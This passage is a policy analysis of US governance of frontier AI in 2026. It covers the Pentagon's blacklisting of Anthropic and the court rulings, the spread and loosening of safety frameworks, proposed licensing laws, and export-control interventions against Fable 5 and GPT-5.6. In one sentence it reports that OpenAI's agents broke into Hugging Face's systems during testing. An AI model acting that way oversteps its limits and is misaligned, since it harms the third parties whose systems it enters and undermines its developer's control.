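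Lin's finding that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy can be reconciled with Katsas's premise if the two concern different times. Anthropic cannot access a model that the Pentagon has installed, but it could train the next one to refuse surveillance work. The Pentagon could discover those refusals in testing, though no test can cover every situation a weapon might face in combat. How serious the risk was therefore depends on how far the military can trust its testing, which the Pentagon was better placed to judge than either court.

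Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only manipulation that is similarly subversive or deceptive. If it covered every deliberate design choice, she argued, the earlier words would add almost nothing. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that enforces a restriction the secretary dislikes must agree to his demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

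The wording of FASCSA partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", presumably to make the newer law cover more. The list also includes extracting data, with no mention of motive. But the majority's definition is so broad that it is hard to find a software supplier it doesn't cover. Lawyers writing in National Law Review suggest that it could cover a company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or one that can send out updates. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe the threats it had in mind.

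AI developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the secretary could designate almost any of them. OpenAI's classifiers seem to fit the definition even better than Claude's training, because OpenAI can update them while the Pentagon is using the system. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The panel did not apply the second requirement strictly, and accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

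### The position after the rulings

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still use Anthropic's products, and contractors can use them for other customers. National Law Review notes that contractors must not use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract", and that it is unclear whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may therefore remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. The government itself has been less cautious. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was an early user of Anthropic's Mythos model.

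On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, and that the secretary bypassed the statute's protections for notice and response. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process precedents. In August, the same court had held that the Pentagon should have let another company, Hesai, respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

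Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request along with former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government also looked likely in August to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*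 (2026).

### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while Congress and the courts limit what those forces may do. If a company adds its own limits, people whom nobody elected get a say in which lawful operations go ahead. Those limits may also put soldiers at risk. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer facing an incoming missile would not have time to wait for an answer.

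Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a vendor keeping "control over lawful military uses of its technology" when a mission depends on that vendor. Katsas made a similar point at the end of his opinion. He held that the president and the secretary must balance the risk that an overly constrained model shuts down during an operation against the risk that an unconstrained one hallucinates targets.

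This argument is convincing as a reason to let the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but less so as a reason to penalise the supplier it leaves. It also depends heavily on the word "lawful". The officials who want to carry out an operation are usually the first to decide whether it is legal, and a court may not consider the question until much later, if at all.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe or wrong. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another vendor. The company's position on autonomous weapons was also a judgement about how reliable its own product was. An engine maker that knows its engine fails in extreme cold should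 not have to approve it for Arctic flights, even if the flights are legal.

The surveillance exclusion is harder to defend on those grounds. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but its larger objection was that the law is out of date, which is a political judgement. A company can still act on such a judgement while its customer has alternatives, and Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. The exclusions therefore did not work as a public rule for the Pentagon. They would come closer to a veto if every leading developer adopted them, or if the military could no longer manage without Claude.

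Tillipman criticises both sides for trying to settle such questions by contract, and wants Congress and the courts to answer them instead. She calls the American approach "regulation by contract", in which the rules for military AI come from separate deals between the government and each vendor. These deals bind only their signatories, who can rewrite them without a public debate, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. An American's protection from AI surveillance could then depend on which company's model an agency uses. A statute would apply to every vendor and remain in force under the next president and the next chief executive.

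Congress has already passed laws that bear on the dispute. Surveillance statutes and the Fourth Amendment limit the government regardless of its contracts, and Hegseth excluded Anthropic under a law Congress wrote. But judges disagree about what that law means, and Anthropic complains that Congress passed the surveillance statutes before anyone could analyse data on this scale. Legislators could resolve much of the dispute with fairly short amendments, such as one specifying whether FASCSA requires bad faith and another defining when AI analysis of Americans' records counts as surveillance. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but incident reports would not determine which uses are allowed.

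## How one company's rule spreads, becomes law or collapses

Anthropic's two limits on military use applied only to Anthropic, and most company rules likewise start out covering only the company that wrote them. A few later cover a whole industry or become law, while others fail because customers go elsewhere or the company backs away from them. Within three years, frontier safety frameworks have spread, become law and lost some of their force.

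### Routes from one company to an industry

Competitors may copy a rule because it helps the company that has it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, and he has some reason to see this effect because Anthropic's founders set out to improve their rivals. But developers do compete hard for a small number of researchers, who can be choosy about where they work.

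A large customer can spread a rule by demanding it from every supplier. Such a demand may loosen limits as easily as tighten them, and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term loosened them.

Companies can also write a shared standard through an industry body, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried to do since 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum. A government with no law to enforce can ask companies to sign a common pledge. President Biden met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and by September fifteen companies had made commitments on testing and security. Codification, which turns an existing practice or pledge into binding law, usually comes last.

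### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company borrowed from the safety levels that biology laboratories use, with stricter protections for more dangerous capabilities, and promised to pause training if the protections were not ready. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced them, because METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had been promoting the idea, and the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

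At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to each promise a framework. The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese developer that later made GLM-5.2, and several companies that had never published such a framework. The Seoul commitments added a common outline and a deadline of February 2025. They also kept the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, though each company chose its own.

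The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits developers' choice of which dangers to assess. Every signatory with a highly capable model must assess four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code requires less openness than the Seoul commitments, because a developer sends its full safety framework to the Commission's AI Office and may publish only a summary.

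California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a company's thresholds or require it to promise to stop. The state can enforce the framework a company has published, but the company can loosen it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

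On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control in the accord. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

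The accord's outside audit and board committee go further than SB 53. However, the accord does not create a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can pick its own examiner. The accord's four layers contain no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model, and the auditor reports to the company's board rather than to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

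| Step | Companies covered | Must a company hold back a dangerous model? | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | One | Yes, by its own thresholds | Its own staff and board | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first | Yes, in extreme cases, by its own thresholds | The company, with outside evaluators optional | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signatories with the most capable models | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
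| SB 53, 2025 | Large developers under Californian law | No | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six | No | An outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The two steps taken in 2025 introduced penalties, but neither American text retained the promise to withhold a dangerous model, the commitment most likely to cost a developer money.

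### When users can switch

A restriction on one company's products blocks a use only if people cannot get the same thing elsewhere. In a simple model, if the restriction covers a share r of supply and a share s of affected users can switch to an unrestricted supplier, it blocks a share r(1 − s) of the use.

Suppose that developers with 90% of the market refuse to let their models write working exploits for software flaws, so r = 0.9. If only a fifth of the affected users can switch to another model (s = 0.2), the refusal blocks 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the use. If nine-tenths can switch (s = 0.9), it blocks 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Persuading the rest of the market to refuse would raise that only to 10% if users could still switch as easily, perhaps to a model they had already downloaded. Keeping r at 0.9 and reducing s from 0.9 to 0.8 would double the blocked share from 9% to 18%.

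The formula doesn't account for how r and s affect each other. Users have fewer places to go as more suppliers adopt a restriction. The people most determined to do harm will probably try hardest to switch, so a restriction may stop many curious users but few attackers. The formula also treats a slower or less capable substitute as a full replacement.

Some users switched models easily in 2026. Hugging Face, for example, turned to GLM-5.2 after the attack on its systems. Companies also began to keep several suppliers, particularly after the US government restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told the news agency AFP that "no one buys only one" any more.

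The same report includes figures from OpenRouter, a platform that sends customers' requests to many models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek took a clear lead. But the fall began months before the June restrictions, and price could also explain it, since closed models had been getting more expensive to use and open ones cost less. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service designed for switching models, which would be harder for a bank that has built its software around Claude.

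The three companies' share could have fallen without them losing business. If total traffic on the platform had doubled over those months, their own traffic would have grown by a fifth. More importantly, the figures cover every kind of request, most of which no developer restricts. They suggest that many software developers can change models quickly, which is relevant to s, but they don't measure how many people switched to get around a limit.

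### Developers that loosened their own frameworks

Several developers have used this reasoning to qualify their own promises. In its revised framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that some protections would help society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, said publicly that it was making the adjustment, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

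Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to stop development unilaterally if it could not put the necessary protections in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company had written the first such framework and now withdrew its strictest commitment, though it also promised more regular risk reports. California's SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change.

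The argument for relaxing safeguards when rivals lack them is reasonable for some dangers. If anyone can download a model that writes convincing spam, a developer that blocks spam achieves little and inconveniences its customers. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and a competitor's poor safeguards would not have made that any less likely or less harmful. A framework could let a company relax its limits on customers in response to rivals, but not the controls on its own experiments.

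Companies sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", as Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). Both companies could tolerate a delay of weeks, but they have been less willing to promise in advance to accept a delay however long it lasts.

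### Self-regulation as a way to avoid law

Companies may adopt voluntary limits partly to prevent stricter laws. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out this argument about pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a stricter law have to organise, which takes time and money. If companies clean up voluntarily first, a law would add less, and campaigning for it may no longer be worthwhile.

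Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 10, but campaigning for it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. Companies then adopt voluntary measures worth 7. A law would now add only 3, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gains 7 instead of 6, and the companies avoid the more expensive law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed that both sides can gain like this under certain conditions. They also found that American companies reduced their toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups was higher, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

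The public gains only if the voluntary measures last. A factory seldom removes a filter once it has installed one, but a developer can quickly rewrite its framework. If the measures shrink from 7 to 2 after the campaign ends, the public would have been better off with the law. People could organise again, but they would have to pay for a second campaign after a period with little protection.

Some of AI's history fits this account. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and opposed SB 1047 the same summer. A table by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter AI rules, lists all three as supporters in 2025 of federal pre-emption, meaning a national rule that would override state laws. Anthropic opposed pre-emption. It had asked for changes that softened SB 1047, then cautiously supported the bill. But opposing a law after signing a pledge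 doesn't show that the pledge defeated the law. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

The White House accord is a better example, though the government seems to have wanted a substitute for law at least as much as the companies did. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. Two months later he was asking Congress for more, which a company trying to avoid a law would be unlikely to do unless it expected one anyway and wanted to influence its contents.

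### The laws that companies proposed

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws like SB 53 that made developers disclose their safety procedures, because it thought nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos had made the risks plain and that disclosure was no longer enough. Comparing powerful models to aircraft, he proposed that outside experts test each one for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block a model that failed. He wanted the law to limit that power to these four dangers and to guard against political favouritism.

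His essay of 30 November went beyond the release of models to their training and use inside the company. It proposes five elements for a law:

- risk assessments that cover internal training and use as well as release
- tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to develop its successors
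- power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities outrun its safeguards

Anthropic will itself try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That gives some idea of how long a company thinks it can wait when its competitors do not wait at all. Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

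Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would let a developer pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They suggest judging capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but do not explain how. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role, does not specify the first limit and names nobody to check compliance. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. As it stands, the proposal is a shared standard among companies, and it would need a statute or a treaty to bind a developer that refused to join.

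Other developers want different things from government. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' positions. Google proposes a body that the industry would pay for and the government would supervise, with developers certifying their own models before major releases. In 2023, Microsoft proposed requiring licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead, and instead offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff. The companies agree much more on the need for some government involvement than on whether anyone should be able to stop them.

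Some politicians think even Amodei's version is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve its established companies instead of the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a maker of patented drugs who designs an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell a generic version.

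The economic part of the charge is that an audit costs small and large companies about the same, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income. Sacks adds that large developers can spread the expense over one model family, while businesses increasingly use many small, customised models.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Its June proposal supports this claim. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold matches the one in the EU's AI Act, and the revenue threshold matches California's. The proposal would not cover a start-up that adapts a small model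 for hospitals.

Larger companies still have an advantage among those the thresholds cover. Suppose compliance costs every covered developer $10 million a year. A company that had just reached $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, would spend about 0.015%. The smaller company's compliance costs would probably still be modest compared with the cost of the chips it would need to compete.

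Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains comply with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that customers are better off with the rules. The comparison is a little generous to Amodei. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the city can lose a few competitors with little noticeable effect.

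Sacks also asks why the leading developers need a law at all. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his answer to Amodei and Altman in September: "You guys are the frontier." If their unreleased models frighten them, he argued, they can slow down without anyone's permission, and their exposure to lawsuits already gives them a reason to. Each company can slow down alone, and both have done so for a few weeks, but if they agreed to slow down together, they would risk breaking antitrust law by jointly limiting output. Sacks also opposes relaxing that law because he thinks doing so would let them form a cartel. His position leaves each company to accept the disadvantages of its own caution and hope that the other follows.

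Critics have a stronger point about who would do the checking. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If Anthropic could choose a friendly evaluator while its rivals got a hostile one, the law would protect Anthropic wherever its thresholds were set. Anthropic's June framework partly answers this. Pielemeier and colleagues found that its rules on evaluators' independence, which include assigning evaluators at random, were the most detailed in any company's proposal. Townhall complained in September that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more harm. Under the proposal in his November essay, companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed the new rules.

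Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, but a power to block releases would affect their developers most. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so an evaluator has good reason to be strict. Any American developer large enough to train a rival to Claude and give it away would probably be above the thresholds. Whatever Anthropic's motives for proposing the law, it would then face less competition from free American models, and the public might still be safer.

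An American law would also leave Chinese open-weight models available to anyone who had downloaded them, so s in the illustration above would stay high. Amodei wants to combine his law with blocks on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and on remote access from China to data centres. Those measures could at most delay the next Chinese model.

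## When the government intervenes case by case

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back, though it had published no rule for doing either and President Trump had just ruled out a licensing system. Congress has not passed a law like the one Amodei wants, which would let officials test a frontier model and block it if it failed.

### Executive Order 14409

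Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defence agency 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would let a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

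An earlier draft of the order, which Trump shelved in May, allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press. The signed order rejects that approach by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

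That disclaimer only stops officials from using that section to justify a licence. Agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer. Within a week of the signing, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

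### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June it received a written order from the Commerce Department to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

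Officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a minor weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", and objected that the order did not follow the transparent statutory process it had publicly called for. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter agreeing with Anthropic's technical argument.

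The administration blamed Anthropic. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, accused the company of releasing the model recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Outsiders could not easily judge between the two accounts, because the government had published neither its evidence nor a standard for how serious a weakness had to be to justify intervention.

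In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter telling a company that it needs one. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models with the White House. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

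When representatives asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extremely strong. If Anthropic describes their view correctly, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown, though they may have reached that view only after the order or considered a different question.

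The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the export controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on how to release current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

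Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier to address the reported weakness and admitted that this would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The effects go beyond the 19-day interruption because Anthropic now has obligations covering models it has not yet built. No other developer has to follow the agreement, and the public knows about it mainly from reports of a letter.

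Foreign customers had the least say. A hospital in Canada could lose a model overnight because of a dispute between an American company and American officials. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry argues that the order undermined the administration's campaign to get other countries to adopt American AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile.

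### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had not used one before to take a working service away from the public.

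The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that may support military intelligence. This regulation applies to a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd because the order covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain how the models would help military intelligence.

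More fundamentally, export rules may not cover the use of Fable 5 at all. They can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and running a model on Anthropic's servers looks similar.

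The government could reply that a foreign competitor can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. But Harvard Law Review points out that under the rules, giving a foreigner a finished program in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to it an export.

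No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore use the same theory again, and a court may again have too little time to consider it.

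The government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s followed a similar course. It classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to send it abroad, even by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student in California, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour, holding that the licensing rules restrained speech in advance and gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final appellate decision. Because Bernstein wanted to publish code he had written, his argument would help a developer that wants to publish a model's weights more than one that sells access to them. But the encryption rules were at least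 public, so Bernstein could read them, ask for a decision and challenge the system while it was still in force.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. The offices wanted time to build the framework that Trump had ordered. US officials had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

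OpenAI agreed, and the next day it released the model to about 20 unnamed organisations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI's announcement was less explicit. It described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI chose them and told officials. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and developers, and Altman called the limited launch "bad news".

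CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Officials were interested in its coding, biology and cybersecurity abilities, according to Quartz (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

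No law required OpenAI to wait, as the official said, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's newest models off the market. Kessler himself connected the two at the July hearing. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that refuses such a request risks losing far more than a few weeks of sales, so OpenAI's agreement is little evidence that it had a real choice.

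On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners for their security models. The White House again described participation as voluntary. The reports centred on Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse that would let a central government body choose which partners got access (Quartz, 2026). Trump's June order had asked for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but did not ask it to choose a developer's customers.

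### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to the finished framework. According to Fortune (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it, which left much of the industry unsure which models it covered and who counted as a trusted partner. A developer that had not attended could not look up the terms its larger competitors had accepted.

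Drawing on leaked details reported by Axios, The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) describes a 30-day review of closed models that might threaten national security. Open-source models are exempt. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees may make only limited use of it. If this account is accurate, the framework also restricts use inside a developer, which American law has barely covered.

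The exemption is strange if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Officials have not explained it. Perhaps they think no open model is capable enough to matter yet, or they want to avoid slowing American competitors to China's open models.

The White House argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information. A spokesperson also said that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was not secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

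On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, the legal authority for it and the participants' names (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement about the documents later that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found.

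Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide. It lists 30 records, with 60 pages in total:

| Record | Pages | Main reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security |
| Draft executive order, 24 May, offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice |
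| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security and commercial confidentiality |

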